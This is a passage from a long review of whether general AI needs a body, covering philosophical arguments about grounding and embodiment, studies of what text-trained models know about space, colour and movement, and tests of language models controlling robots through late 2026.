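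A text-only model can get information about the world second-hand. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, but they can think and talk about it because they heard about it from others, and a language model can learn about it from what people write. It is harder to show that the model has the function of representing the world, because pre-training only teaches it to predict tokens, and whether a prediction is correct depends on the text, not on the world. Coelho Mollo and Millière therefore rely mainly on later training, in which human raters reward truthful answers. They argue that this training gives the model the function of producing true statements, so a false statement counts as a misrepresentation of the world.

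This step is less convincing than the rest. Raters can reward only what they believe to be true, so the model's function may be to produce statements that raters believe. Training that runs the model's code and rewards it for working avoids this problem, but it connects the model to programs rather than to physical things such as bears.

The dispute may matter less for AGI than it seems to. Coelho Mollo and Millière do not claim that a model understands things just because its states refer to them. Harnad wrote in 1990 that symbol grounding is, strictly speaking, a problem for explaining the human mind and not for AI in general. If ungrounded symbols produced all the performance that AI researchers wanted, they would have no reason to demand meaning as well. But he suspected that grounding would improve performance, especially in robotics and machine vision.

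### Thinking without senses

Chalmers examines a more general argument:

1. Language models lack senses.
2. Genuine thought requires senses.
3. Therefore, language models lack genuine thought.

Chalmers mainly argues against the idea that thought requires senses at all, though one could also reply that text input is a kind of sense. He considers a "pure thinker", a being that can think but has never had any senses or even mental images. In a similar thought experiment from the eleventh century, the philosopher Avicenna described a man created floating in space, unable to see anything or feel his own limbs, who would still be certain that he existed. Avicenna's man has senses that he isn't using, so Chalmers imagines an AI system with none. It judges that one plus one is two, then proves that there are infinitely many prime numbers, and neither step seems to require senses. Chalmers concludes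 that pure thinkers are possible unless thinking has some hidden essence that involves sensing, and he finds no good candidate for one.

A pure thinker could also think about itself, about cause and effect, and about the mathematical form that physical laws might take. It could not fully grasp "red", "painful" or "loud", or know how to ride a bicycle. If it could also read and write, it could think about much more. Enough sentences about Barack Obama could let it think about Obama himself, because the people who wrote them had some connection to him. But it would still know red only the way a scientist might after learning all about colour in a black-and-white room.

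This shows at most that a thinker without senses is possible. It doesn't follow that training on text will produce one, and Chalmers doesn't argue that it will. He also thinks a human born with no working senses would very likely never learn to think. Someone who thinks bodies matter for intelligence can therefore accept pure thinkers in principle and still argue that, in practice, intelligence comes from experience.

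### Concepts made from experience

Embodied cognition is the view that thinking depends on the body and its interactions with the world, not just on the brain. Most researchers who hold it don't think that every thought depends on the body. But an argument against bodiless AGI needs a strong version:

1. All concepts, even abstract ones, consist partly of sensory or bodily experience.
2. General reasoning requires such concepts.
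3. Therefore, a system that has never had a body cannot reason generally.

The psychologist Lawrence Barsalou and the philosopher Jesse Prinz have argued that even our mathematical concepts have a sensory basis. Chalmers replies that the evidence supports only the claim that some human concepts have a sensory basis and others, particularly in mathematics, do not. People's way of forming concepts also need not be the only one, and Barsalou allows that AI systems might have concepts without a sensory basis.

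Tan and Jaiswal (2023) argue in *The Path to AGI Goes through Embodiment* that a sentence is only one interpretation of reality. For example, whether you can eat a particular banana depends on who owns it, whether it is made of wax, whether you are allergic and how ripe it is. Any explanation of ripeness ultimately rests on other people having eaten similar bananas without coming to harm. They also argue that even abstract planning requires a sense of what is physically feasible, such as whether there is enough headroom on a route.

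These are good reasons to want more information than one sentence provides, but a body is not the only source of that information. A model can ask whose banana it is, or read what people have learned by eating bananas. An architect can check headroom from a drawing. Tan and Jaiswal also point out that there is no agreed test for AGI, and they think most discerning researchers would be convinced only by a system that controlled a robot successfully for a long time in uncontrolled surroundings. They may be right about what would convince researchers, but a system can have an ability before anyone is convinced that it does.

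In *AGI Is Not Multimodal* (The Gradient, 2025), Spiegel worries that training on text rewards shortcuts. "The fridge is in the apple" is grammatical, but people reject it because they know that fridges are bigger than apples. A language model could reject it without any idea of size, by learning a rule about which nouns can go inside which others. Spiegel suspects that language models have memorised a vast number of such abstract rules instead of learning how the world works.

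However, shortcuts are not always easier to learn. If a model knows 10,000 nouns, comparing sizes with a separate rule for every ordered pair takes about 100 million rules. Storing a rough size for each noun takes only 10,000 numbers, and it also works for pairs that never appeared in the training text. Learning to predict text can therefore lead a model to learn about the world, though experiments are needed to establish how far this happens.

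Spiegel also thinks that adding images and robot actions to a language model is the wrong approach, at least in the near term, because developers usually process each kind of data separately and then join the results. He prefers a system that learns to see, read, write and move by interacting with its environment. But part of his case depends on defining AGI to include physical tasks such as repairing a car and untying a knot.

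### The argument from animals

In *NeuroAI and Beyond*, a report on a workshop of neuroscientists and AI researchers, Fellous, Cauwenberghs and colleagues (2026) hypothesise that embodiment is necessary for general intelligence, though perhaps not sufficient. They think so because the only agents everyone agrees are intelligent have bodies, and because complex human behaviour is evolutionarily continuous with that of animals such as octopuses and chimpanzees.

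This is weak evidence that general intelligence requires a body. All of these agents also consist of living cells and need food, but few people would conclude that an AGI has to eat. Ma and Narayanan suggest that animals became intelligent because survival is a long and difficult task in a changing environment, and that a sufficiently complex digital environment could present equally difficult tasks. This is also a conjecture, but it explains the same facts without making the body essential.

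Fellous and colleagues also define embodiment broadly enough to include simulated systems, so a program with a virtual body in a virtual world could satisfy their hypothesis. One contributor, the computer scientist Christopher Kanan, wants to retire the term AGI because it covers two different goals. He expects language models with software tools to give each person the equivalent of a large virtual workforce, but he thinks human-like AI would require continual learning and some form of embodiment.

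### How much data does a child see?

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, has long thought that text is too limited a source of knowledge. In 2022 he and the philosopher Jacob Browning wrote of language models that "their knowledge begins and ends with more words", in a passage that Chalmers quotes. In early 2024 LeCun supported this view by comparing how much data a child receives through sight with how much a language model is trained on. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the two optic nerves together have about 2 million fibres, each carrying perhaps 10 bytes a second. A large language model of the time was trained on about 10 trillion tokens of 2 bytes each.

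Child: 16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 2,000,000 fibres × 10 bytes ≈ 1,150 trillion bytes

Model: 10 trillion tokens × 2 bytes = 20 trillion bytes

The child has received more than 50 times as much data. LeCun concluded that AI will never reach human level without learning from high-bandwidth senses such as vision.

In later talks he used 1 byte per fibre per second, which reduces the child's total to about 115 trillion bytes. Training sets had meanwhile grown to around 30 trillion tokens, or about 90 trillion bytes at 3 bytes per token. The comparison is still striking, because a person reading eight hours a day would need about half a million years to read that much text. But the two totals are now roughly equal instead of differing 50-fold, mostly because one uncertain estimate fell by a factor of ten.

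More basically, bytes are a poor measure of information. An hour of television static can fill as many bytes as an hour of film, but there is nothing to learn from it. A child's view is also repetitive, since the bedroom ceiling looks much the same from one second to the next. Text contains what people thought worth writing down. The statement that water boils at 100°C at sea level takes fewer than 50 bytes, and a child could watch water boil for years without discovering it.

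LeCun has replied that repetition is useful because a network that learns by prediction needs regularities in its data. This is true, but it means that the number of bytes matters less than which regularities the data contains and whether text contains them too. His calculation counted only data from the eyes, and children who are born blind receive almost none of it, yet they learn to reason. LeCun accepts this and points out that touch also has a high bandwidth, so his conclusion may still hold.

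LeCun's argument, even if correct, is about data rather than bodies. People upload about 500 hours of video to YouTube every minute, or 16,000 hours in roughly half an hour. Tan and Jaiswal note that his work on world models (systems that predict how the world will change) barely mentions embodiment. His argument therefore counts against a text-only model much more than against one that also learns from video. But a model can't push an object in a video to see whether it falls over.

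### Grounding without a body

Ma and Narayanan consider this sort of interaction essential, but they don't think it has to be physical. Their argument is:

1. An agent is intelligent if it has motivation, can predict, understands causes and learns from experience.
2. None of these abilities requires a body, although all except prediction require grounding.
3. Therefore, intelligence requires grounding but not a body.

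They chose the four properties to satisfy five published definitions of intelligence, including Legg and Hutter's. They use "grounding" to mean that something outside the symbols gives the symbols consistent meanings. A computer's file system can do this, because a "delete" command removes a file. Does a text-only model with software tools have all four properties?

A reasoning language model can predict, since pre-training teaches it to. Some contributors to *NeuroAI and Beyond* define motivation as the ability to rank situations as better or worse for achieving a goal. They accept that an algorithm could be intelligent even if it only did as instructed, so a model that pursues a user's goal meets their requirement for motivation. It would not satisfy another contributor, the computer scientist Ali Minai, who thinks that general intelligence requires an agent to have its own drives and goals.

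A model with tools can also investigate causes. It can change one line of a program, see an error disappear, then restore the line to check whether the error returns. This is a real experiment, but on software rather than plants or bridges.

Learning from experience is the most doubtful of the four. Ma and Narayanan count changes outside the agent as learning, so a model qualifies if it saves notes about what went wrong and uses them next time. But Fellous and colleagues point out that a language model's weights do not change while it is in use. Notes are good for facts and procedures, but it is less clear that they can replace the practice that turns a beginner into an expert. A body would not solve this problem, because a robot controlled by the same fixed network would have it too.

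A text-only model with tools therefore meets all four conditions as Ma and Narayanan define them, at least in a digital environment. A chess program that learns by playing against itself also meets them within the game. Agents can have these properties to different degrees, so having all four does not mean that an agent reasons like a human. Ma and Narayanan make a good case that none of the four requires a body in principle, but they do not show that an agent without a body can develop all of them to a human level.

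They also consider the objection that reality contains more detail than symbols can convey. They reply that digital samples can reproduce a continuous signal exactly if the sampling rate is more than twice the signal's highest frequency, and that human senses have limited resolution anyway. This is a good argument that cameras and microphones can capture enough detail, but it doesn't help a model that has only text. They also argue that intelligence doesn't require physical intuition and that a system could in theory learn it from video, though they concede that having a body may be the only practical way to acquire it.

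### Which arguments are about reasoning?

Even if all these arguments were sound, only some would show that a model without a body can't reason at a human level. The others would show that it lacks something else people have.

| Argument | Would it rule out human-level reasoning? | What would the model lack? |
|---|---|---|
| Harnad's dictionary | No, by his own account | Meaning of its own |
| Bender and Koller's octopus | Partly, for unfamiliar physical situations | Understanding of what it writes |
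| Thought requires senses | Yes, if reasoning must be genuine thought, though its answers might be just as good | Any real thoughts |
| Strong embodied cognition | Yes | Concepts in general |
| Weak embodied cognition | No | Some human concepts, such as "red" |
| Tan and Jaiswal's robot test | No, though people might remain unconvinced | A convincing demonstration |
| Spiegel's shortcuts | Partly, for physical problems | A model of the physical world |
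| Fellous and colleagues' animals | Yes, unless it had a simulated body | General intelligence |
| LeCun's data argument | Yes for a text-only model, but not for one that learns from enough video | Knowledge that comes from the senses |

A missing concept could still make a model's reasoning worse. Chalmers suggests that an ideal reasoner in the black-and-white room could answer the same questions about red before leaving it as after, but a less than ideal one might do better once she had seen the colour. Similarly, a model that has read everything about door handles might design one that is awkward to hold. If Bender and Koller or Spiegel are right, models trained on text should make such mistakes most often in physical situations unlike any in their training data.

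## What do models trained on text know about the physical world?

If text leaves gaps in a model's knowledge, they should show up most clearly in questions about physical things. Researchers look for these gaps by comparing a model's answers with people's, by searching inside the model for information about the world, or by training two matched models, only one of them on images. So far, the results suggest text conveys a lot about where things are and what they look like, but less about how people move their bodies. Training on images greatly improves a model's perception and often slightly improves its spatial reasoning.

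### Finding a map inside a model

In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) tested whether Meta's Llama 2 models had learned where places are. They ran the names of 39,585 places around the world through each model. As a model processes a name, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called an internal state. They saved these states and looked for a formula that would turn them into latitudes and longitudes.

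The formula they used is called a linear probe. It multiplies each number in the state by a fixed weight and adds up the results. Suppose, to keep things simple, that each city's state had only two numbers, (2, 1) for Paris and (1, 1) for Cairo. Paris is about 49° north and Cairo about 30°, so weights of 19 and 11 give the right latitudes:

Paris: 19 × 2 + 11 × 1 = 49

Cairo: 19 × 1 + 11 × 1 = 30

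This proves nothing yet, because we can nearly always find two weights that fit two cities. We need to test the probe on a city that we did not use to choose the weights. If Oslo's state is (2.5, 1.1), the probe predicts 19 × 2.5 + 11 × 1.1 = 59.6, and Oslo is about 60° north. If the probe does this well on thousands of new places, the states must contain information about latitude.

Llama 2's states have between 4,096 and 8,192 numbers, depending on the size of the model. With that many weights, a probe could memorise its training examples, so Gurnee and Tegmark penalised large weights. The best weights are then

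W = (AᵀA + λI)⁻¹AᵀY

where A contains the states, Y contains the true coordinates, I is the identity matrix and λ sets the size of the penalty.

The probe explained 91% of the variation in coordinates worldwide for the largest model, measured on places it was not trained on. The figure was 86% within the United States but only 36% within New York City, where many of the places were obscure. Smaller models did worse on all three maps.

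The probe might produce the world map even if the model's states record only which country a place is in, because it could learn from its training examples where each country is. To test this, Gurnee and Tegmark left one country at a time out of the probe's training examples. They measured error as the share of all predictions that landed closer to a place's true position than its own prediction did, so random guessing would score 0.5. Leaving countries out raised the average error for the largest model from 0.07 to 0.16. The probe tended to get a left-out country's position relative to other countries right, but not its exact location. The researchers considered this weak evidence that the model itself had learned some geography.

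This work built on earlier research, including a 2022 paper by Patel and Pavlick that found similar structure for colours and spatial terms. For example, a model trained on text can learn that red is more like orange than like green. These results count against the idea that language models learn only which words go together. But people often write about which towns are near each other and which colours look alike, so maps and colours are a fairly easy test. A probe also shows only that information is present, and the model may not use it.

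### Comparing ratings of words

Psychologists have asked thousands of people to rate how exciting a flower is, how much they experience it by smell, and how much they experience it through actions of the torso. In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) gave the same instructions to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two Google models, PaLM and Gemini. The models rated about 4,400 words on 18 scales. Seven covered general properties such as pleasantness and size, six covered the senses, and five covered movements of different parts of the body.

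The researchers measured agreement by rank correlation, which is 1 if two raters put the words in the same order and 0 if their orders are unrelated. Because people also disagree with each other, the researchers tested whether each model agreed with a person as well as another person did. The models did so in 16 of 28 comparisons on the general scales (four models on seven scales), but in only 4 of 24 for the senses and 2 of 20 for movement.

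GPT-4 achieved both successes on movement and all four on the senses. On sight, touch and use of the hands, GPT-4's ratings agreed with individual people's ratings better than those people's ratings agreed with each other. So a language model can sometimes match people on touch, and the most consistent weakness was in movement. Xu and colleagues suggest that people may seldom describe their movements in writing, or that concepts of movement may depend more on having a body. We can't tell from these ratings which explanation is right.

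They also compared each company's older text-only model with its newer one, which they describe as trained on images. GPT-4 improved most over GPT-3.5 on the scales most closely related to sight. How closely a scale related to sight explained 70% of the variation in improvement between scales for GPT-4, but only 26% for Gemini compared with PaLM. The newer models probably differed from the older ones in other ways too, so training on images may not explain all of the improvement.

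Models may also have seen the human ratings during training, since the ratings are on the internet. *Chinese sensorimotor and embodiment norms for 3,000 lexicalized concepts* (2026) avoids this problem by predicting ratings with simple statistical models based on which words occur together, instead of asking a large language model. Leaked answers could have inflated the agreement that Xu and colleagues found, but they can't explain why the agreement was so low for movement.

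The ratings are also weak evidence about practical reasoning. A model could misjudge how much people use their torsos when they experience a flower and still work out how to get a heavy vase down a flight of stairs.

### What do people who have never seen know about colour?

People blind from birth show how much a person can learn about appearance without seeing. Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019), in *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, asked 20 such people and a group of sighted people to sort 30 animals by shape, skin texture and colour. The two groups' sortings correlated at 0.81 for shape, 0.77 for texture and only 0.35 for colour.

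This is surprising, because sighted people find colour the easiest of the three to put into words. If blind people learned about animals mainly by remembering descriptions, they should have done best on colour. Kim and colleagues conclude that blind people mostly infer an animal's appearance from what kind of animal it is. For instance, the blind participants treated bats as having skin like a mammal's but a shape like a bird's. But inference has limits. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* points out that blind and sighted people both knew that elephants are larger than bears, but only the sighted ones judged bears to be larger than cows.

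Blind people may also understand a colour's purpose without knowing which colour it is. *Blind and sighted people understand colour similarly* (Barratt, 2021) describes a later experiment by Kim's team in which only half the blind participants said that bananas were yellow. But the blind participants knew, as sighted people did, that two stop signs are more likely to be the same colour than two books. Both groups also reasoned in the same way about objects from an imaginary island, which no participant could have seen or heard of. *Is Red Heavier Than Yellow Even for Blind?* (Barilari, de Heering and colleagues, 2018) found that people who became blind early in life, like sighted people, think red is heavier than yellow, though less strongly.

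In *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories*, Hauptman, Keil and colleagues (2025) asked 19 people blind from birth, 59 sighted people and GPT-4 how many colours each of 60 objects was likely to have. Half of the objects benefit from being colourful, such as a book of fairy tales, and half do not, such as an instruction manual. On average, sighted participants' answers correlated at 0.72 with those of a separate sighted group, and blind participants' answers at 0.59. GPT-4's answers correlated at about 0.5 with those of both blind and sighted people. Like people, GPT-4 gave more colours to the objects that benefit from them, but a few of its answers were bizarre, including the one for scrapbooking tape.

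GPT-4 explained its estimate for instruction manuals by citing "most I've seen". It had presumably never seen one, so its explanations are poor evidence of how it reached its answers. Hauptman and colleagues leave open whether GPT-4 reasons about what colours are for, as blind people seem to, or relies on its enormous memory. It does know facts that a blind person might never come across, such as that axolotls are pink.

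Hauptman and colleagues describe the version of GPT-4 they used as trained only on text, while Xu and colleagues count GPT-4 as trained on images too. Outsiders know little about its training, so neither study cleanly shows which knowledge came from text and which from images. The comparison with blind people is also imperfect, because they can touch, hear and move. Their knowledge shows that people can learn about appearance without sight, but not that they could do so without a body.

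### How text helps a model to see

Researchers have to train a model themselves to know exactly what it has learned from. Han, Tong and colleagues (2025) did this in more than 100 experiments at Meta, described in *Learning to See Before Seeing*. In one set, they trained 16 language models, each on a different kind of text, such as computer code, law or writing about food. They then connected each model to a vision encoder, a network that converts pictures into numbers the model can use, and gave every model the same further training with images. Any difference in how well the models answered questions about pictures must therefore have come from the text.

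Reasoning text, such as code, mathematics and science, often helped visual reasoning more than descriptions of how things look. Models improved steadily as the researchers raised the share of reasoning text to 75%, while visual descriptions helped at first but adding more soon made little difference. In a search for the best mixture, the top scorer contained about 60% reasoning text and 15% visual description, but average scores ranged only from 30.7% to 32.7%, so the exact proportions may not matter much. Perception, such as reading small print in a picture, depended more on the vision encoder and the training with images.

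Other researchers have found the same division between reasoning and perception in models that can already see. *Text-Centric Post-Training for Omni-Modal Reasoning* (2026) reports that training a model to reason using only text improved all nine of its scores for reasoning about sound and video but worsened its perception. In *VOLD* (2025), similar training raised a vision model's reasoning score on one benchmark from 53.5% to 55.9% and lowered its perception score from 58.4% to 54.4%. A model trained to reason using images showed the same pattern, so the loss may come from reasoning training in general rather than the lack of images.

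Scores on visual tests need careful interpretation, because a model may not need the picture to answer. In *Spatial Reasoning with Vision-Language Models in Ego-Centric Multi-View Scenes* (2025), GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro averaged 58.8% on questions about the layout of scenes when given the images and 53.8% without them. The score without images was still well above chance, presumably because general knowledge of streets and rooms was often enough to answer correctly.

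### Does training on images improve reasoning?

Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026) made the cleanest comparison in *More Than Seeing*. They trained pairs of models from scratch on the same text in the same order, including text that accompanied images. One model in each pair received the images, and the other received blanks of the same length. They then tested both models without images.

Training on images made almost no difference to general language ability, including mathematics, logic and coding. It did help with spatial problems described in words, on which the largest model scored 44.3% with image training and 39.9% without. The benefit was most consistent for locating objects, following routes and planning how to stack blocks. For geometry and physical common sense, the average benefit over the course of training was close to zero.

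*Can LLMs See Without Pixels?* (2026) also used text-only questions and found gaps of a similar size between published language models and the versions their developers had adapted to process images.

| Test and model | Without image training | With image training |
|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues, largest model | 39.9% | 44.3% |
| *Can LLMs See Without Pixels?*, Qwen3 8B | 37.9% | 42.1% |
| *Can LLMs See Without Pixels?*, Qwen2.5 72B | 42.6% | 45.5% |

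Other changes helped more than adding images. In Wu and colleagues' tests without images, increasing the model's size raised the score by about 25 points from the smallest model's 15.1%, whereas adding images raised scores by only about 4 points. In *Can LLMs See Without Pixels?*, letting models reason before they answered produced the largest improvement.

The largest model solved 27.6% of the block-stacking problems when trained with images and 21.0% when trained without them. The version trained with images produced fewer plans that were legal but failed to reach the goal, and many of the other version's plans were too short. However, the version trained with images broke the rules about twice as often, for example by trying to pick up a block that had another on top of it. Images seem to have made the model better at organising a plan but no better at checking whether each step was physically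 possible.

*Grid Spatial Understanding* (2026), however, found no clear relationship between visual training and how well models reason about grids described in text. On its navigation tasks, the image-trained version of Mistral beat the text-only version, but the reverse was true for Qwen.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training*, wanted to know whether models use what they learned from images when there is no image. A probe can't answer this, so they removed information from the model and watched what happened. They averaged a model's internal states for text, did the same for images, and subtracted one average from the other. The result, scaled to length 1, is a direction v that separates text from images. As the model worked on a problem, they took the part of each state h that lay along this direction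 and removed it:

h ← h − (h · v)v

Removing this direction from the model Chameleon-7B reduced its accuracy on navigation problems by 27.6 percentage points, while its accuracy on logic problems rose by 5.6 points. Removing random directions did not have the same effect. The researchers found a similar pattern, with larger losses on spatial problems than on symbolic ones, in nine of the ten models they tested. The tenth also showed it after they calculated the direction differently.

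This is good evidence that image-trained models use something related to vision when they reason about space in words. It does not show that they picture the scene, and a text-only model might still solve the problems in another way. Zhang and colleagues found that text-only Qwen models already depended on a similar direction, which image training strengthened. But removing Chameleon's direction from LLaMA-7B, a comparable text-only model, lowered its navigation score by only 2 points.

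Images can improve reasoning, but only slightly and mostly on spatial problems. They mainly improve perception. *What MLLMs Learn about When they Learn about Multimodal Reasoning* (2025) tested this by presenting the same problems as diagrams and as written descriptions. If a model had already been trained well on reasoning with text, further training with images mainly improved its ability to read the diagrams.

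### Which gaps have closed?

Newer models get many more facts right about how things look. According to Hauptman and colleagues, some smaller language models give green as the colour of bananas because people mention a banana's colour more often when it is unusual. GPT-4 rarely makes this mistake with common objects. It also closed most of the gap in ratings of sight and touch that Xu and colleagues found with GPT-3.5. Their results for movement are from the same generation of models, so they may be out of date.

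Models still did poorly on unfamiliar spatial problems well into 2026. *Is Visual Prompting All You Need?* (2026) tested seven openly available models on spatial puzzles written as text. People solve 98% of them, but the best model, Qwen 3.5 397B, solved only 38%, or 48% when given a picture labelled with text symbols. *How Do LLMs and VLMs Understand Viewpoint Rotation Without Vision?* (2026) tested whether models could follow a written description of someone turning around. Image-trained models beat text-only ones, but all of them did poorly. *SpatiaLQA* (2026) tested 41 models that accept images, and even the best were far behind people, especially at working out what has to happen before an action is possible.

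A model that can process an image may still see it poorly. *Can Vision-Language Models See Squares?* (2026) tested how well Claude Opus, ChatGPT 5.2 and Gemini 3 could copy 15 by 15 grids of filled and empty cells. The models got 84% to 91% of the cells right when the picture showed them as text characters. Their scores on a stricter measure fell by 34 to 54 points when the same pattern appeared as black and white squares, apparently because they had been relying on their ability to read.

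All these tests were published before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Astra did well on the unfamiliar puzzles of ARC-AGI-3, which suggests that the best models may have since closed part of the gap in spatial reasoning.

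## Can a reasoning model act in the physical world without a body of its own?

A model that knows where things are still needs a way to move them. It can send commands to existing machines, tell people what to do, or control a robot. These methods all work to some extent, but they fail in different situations.

### Machines that already take orders from software

Many factory and laboratory machines already take their instructions as files or typed commands. Suppose a model designs a metal bracket and sends a cutting program to a milling machine. The machine's own controller moves the tool at full speed, and the model gets back status messages, sensor readings and perhaps a photograph. An automated laboratory's pipetting machine works in much the same way. The model can reason for a minute between commands because the machine can safely wait.

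In *Robot-Use Agents*, the MIT computer scientist Isola (2026) thinks this could extend to any device with an internet connection, including cars and robots. The device's software would only have to send sensor data to the model and accept its commands, so a software update could quickly let the model control an old machine. He warns that hackers could exploit the same connection.

A model that acts by controlling a machine is limited to what that machine can do. A milling machine can't fetch a block of aluminium or clear away the shavings unless somebody has built equipment for that too. Its sensors also measure only what its designers chose. If a clamp slips and no sensor monitors it, the model may receive a message that the job finished normally.

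### Directing people

People are much more adaptable than milling machines. A model can send someone the instruction "clear the shavings" without specifying any movements, and the person will find another way if the brush is missing. The model sends messages, schedules and payments, and receives replies, photographs and receipts. But it gets only the information people report, and it has to request the right details.

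Anthropic's Project Fetch, from 2025, is an early example of people acting on a model's advice. Two teams of staff who were not roboticists tried to make a robot dog fetch a beach ball, and only one team could use Claude. That team completed seven of eight tasks, against six for the other, and took about half as long on the tasks both completed. However, the people were in charge and could ignore bad advice.

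An AI-run shop in San Francisco lost about $62,000 in its first four months, according to the Chinese technology site Huxiu (2026) in *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？*. Huxiu blames poor judgment, saying the AI fell behind on the rent and approved leave requests without thinking them through. A body wouldn't have prevented either mistake, since a human manager working from home could have paid the rent by bank transfer and checked the schedule before approving leave.

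It is harder to say how much of the loss these mistakes caused. Rent is owed whether or not it is paid on time, so paying late adds only penalties and trouble with the landlord. New shops run by people often lose money too, and there was no similar shop with a human manager for comparison. A manager on site might also have noticed things that the AI could not, such as customers walking past a badly placed shelf. But the AI could just as easily have made the known errors while running an online business.

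### Controlling robots before GPT-6

Robots would let a model act without depending on people's hands. *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026) traces the idea to SayCan, which Google released in 2022. SayCan's language model could work out that cleaning up a spill meant getting a rag and going to the spill, but other software had to move the robot. The next year, Google took a language model that could process images and trained it on 130,000 robot demonstrations. The trained model could turn a camera image and an instruction into numbers for the position and rotation of the robot's gripper. Systems like this are called vision-language-action models, or VLAs.

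General language models, which had no such training, did much worse. In Butter-Bench, a 2025 test by the company Andon Labs, they directed a robot vacuum cleaner through the steps of delivering butter in an office. The best model scored 40%, while people averaged 95%. The vacuum cleaner had no hands, so dexterity can't explain the gap. The models struggled most with planning routes and understanding what people wanted.

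*Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026) followed up Project Fetch by putting models themselves in control of robots. It tested twelve general models on a humanoid, a robot dog and a robot arm, mostly in simulation, and varied how much of the movement other software handled.

| What the model sends | What handles the rest | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Forces for each joint | Nothing | The best models balanced the robot dog for nearly two seconds |
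| A program that sets the forces | The program, at full speed | More models could balance the dog, but none could make the humanoid stand up |
| Movements of the arm's hand | The arm's controller | The best model completed 5.5% of kitchen tasks |
| Walking speed and direction | A network trained to walk | Models completed simple routes but got lost on harder ones |
| Corrections to a VLA's movements | The VLA | Models did far better than when they moved the arm alone |

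One problem was speed. Balancing a legged robot takes about 83 commands a second, but the models needed between two and five seconds for each command, even without reasoning first. Berman and colleagues therefore paused the simulation while a model worked out its next command. If the model instead writes a program to control the robot, the program can react quickly without waiting for the model, but the model has to anticipate what might go wrong.

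Even with the simulation paused, extra reasoning made little difference to most results and sometimes made them worse. The models mainly lacked information about where they were. Telling them which way the robot was facing improved navigation for every model tested, and a cursor that measured the distance to objects raised Claude Mythos Preview's success rate with the robot arm from 6% to 32% on a set of ten tasks. No model managed to walk a real robot dog once around an office, and Grok 4.1 Fast sent the robot rushing toward its target's reflection in a glass door.

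General reasoning was more useful when the VLA's trained skill was not enough. On tasks the VLA had been trained for, it did better alone than with any language model supervising it, because the language models kept overruling its good decisions. But Mythos Preview solved a significant share of three new tasks that the VLA could not do alone.

### What changed in the autumn of 2026

GPT-6 Astra, released in September, could choose exact gripper positions itself. Williams reports that it briefly ranked first on RoboDojo, a test of robot control, ahead of several specialised models. Roboticists soon used it to slice cucumbers and paint the Golden Gate Bridge, though it still had to stop for seconds at a time to think.

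*Modern LLMs as robot control policies* (Toropov, 2026) describes a test on a real two-armed robot in which Astra picked out the right object 90% of the time, compared with 30% for conventional control software. Each attempt cost about $5. When Astra could only choose from a list of ready-made movements, it succeeded 25% of the time on an easier version of the task. Earlier models had needed other software to handle the details of movement, but Astra did better when it controlled them itself. The test was small and was run by Toropov's employer, Toloka, which sells data and evaluations to AI developers.

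The best evidence on controlling a whole body comes from *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. The firm gave general models control of a simulated humanoid with 29 joints, two three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. For each of ten tasks, a model had five practice attempts and could keep any notes and code it wrote. It then made ten scored attempts, each in a room with a new layout.

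OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 attempts, Claude Fable 5.2 in 43 and GPT-6.2 Sol in 41. Astra succeeded every time at playing a melody on a toy piano, adding on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart at a conveyor. Every model always walked the robot to its destination. But in 90 attempts across all the models, only five dishes ended up in the dishwasher's rack, and no model got any laundry into the washing machine.

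Controlling real robots is harder. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) combines results from many robot tests into one rating, and by November GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2 ranked first and second, above every dedicated robot model. Yet on RoboDojo's hardest tasks with real robots, the best language model fully completed only one in ten. Each completed task took about 30 minutes and $115 of computing, most of it spent on failed attempts. If nine attempts in ten fail, the average attempt takes about 3 minutes and costs about $12. Playground calculates that within a year the model would complete about nine in ten of these tasks if progress continues at the pace since September, but only about a quarter at the slower pace of the past two years.

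Specialised models are still better at some kinds of manipulation. Xinzhiyuan's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4* describes simulated tests in which four general models beat specialised ones at following instructions and understanding space. All four lost to a specialised model, Paimon, at manipulation tasks such as opening doors and pouring. One general model recognised a cooking pot but picked it up awkwardly. When a prompt told it to hold the handles, it lifted the pot with both hands. It had the necessary control but lacked, or didn't apply, the common knowledge that a pot is lifted by its handles. This fits the earlier finding that models trained on text are weakest on how people move their bodies.

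### A robot on the production line

Google DeepMind instead uses separate models for reasoning and movement. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) introduced the company's newest vision-language-action model in November. According to Ifeng Tech's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), Google tried it in a humanoid robot built by Apptronik on Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany. The robot picked metal brackets out of bulk bins and placed them in containers in the order the line required. One model, Gemini Robotics ER, tracked the progress of the job while Gemini Robotics 2.5 moved the arms and hands.

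The robot succeeded 96% of the time. Google did not publish the number of attempts or how long each took, so we can't tell whether the robot was fast enough to replace a worker. If 96% is the success rate for each bracket, a robot that handled 500 brackets in a shift would get about 20 wrong, and someone would have to find and fix them. Still, the robot was doing real work on a factory line. Song (2026) reports in *谷歌，上线最强机器人模型* that Apptronik's chief executive, Jeff Cardenas, said performance improved markedly after only a few weeks of additional training and fell very little when the robot moved to the factory.

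Progress on other tasks was uneven. The new model closed a toolbox lid in 93% of attempts, while an earlier one never managed it, according to Zhidx's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026). But the new model swept rubbish into a dustpan in only 52% of attempts. An earlier version, Gemini Robotics 2, could unscrew a light bulb in 92% of attempts but could screw one in, which requires lining up the thread first, in only 36%, according to humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control*.

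### Why is laundry harder than arithmetic?

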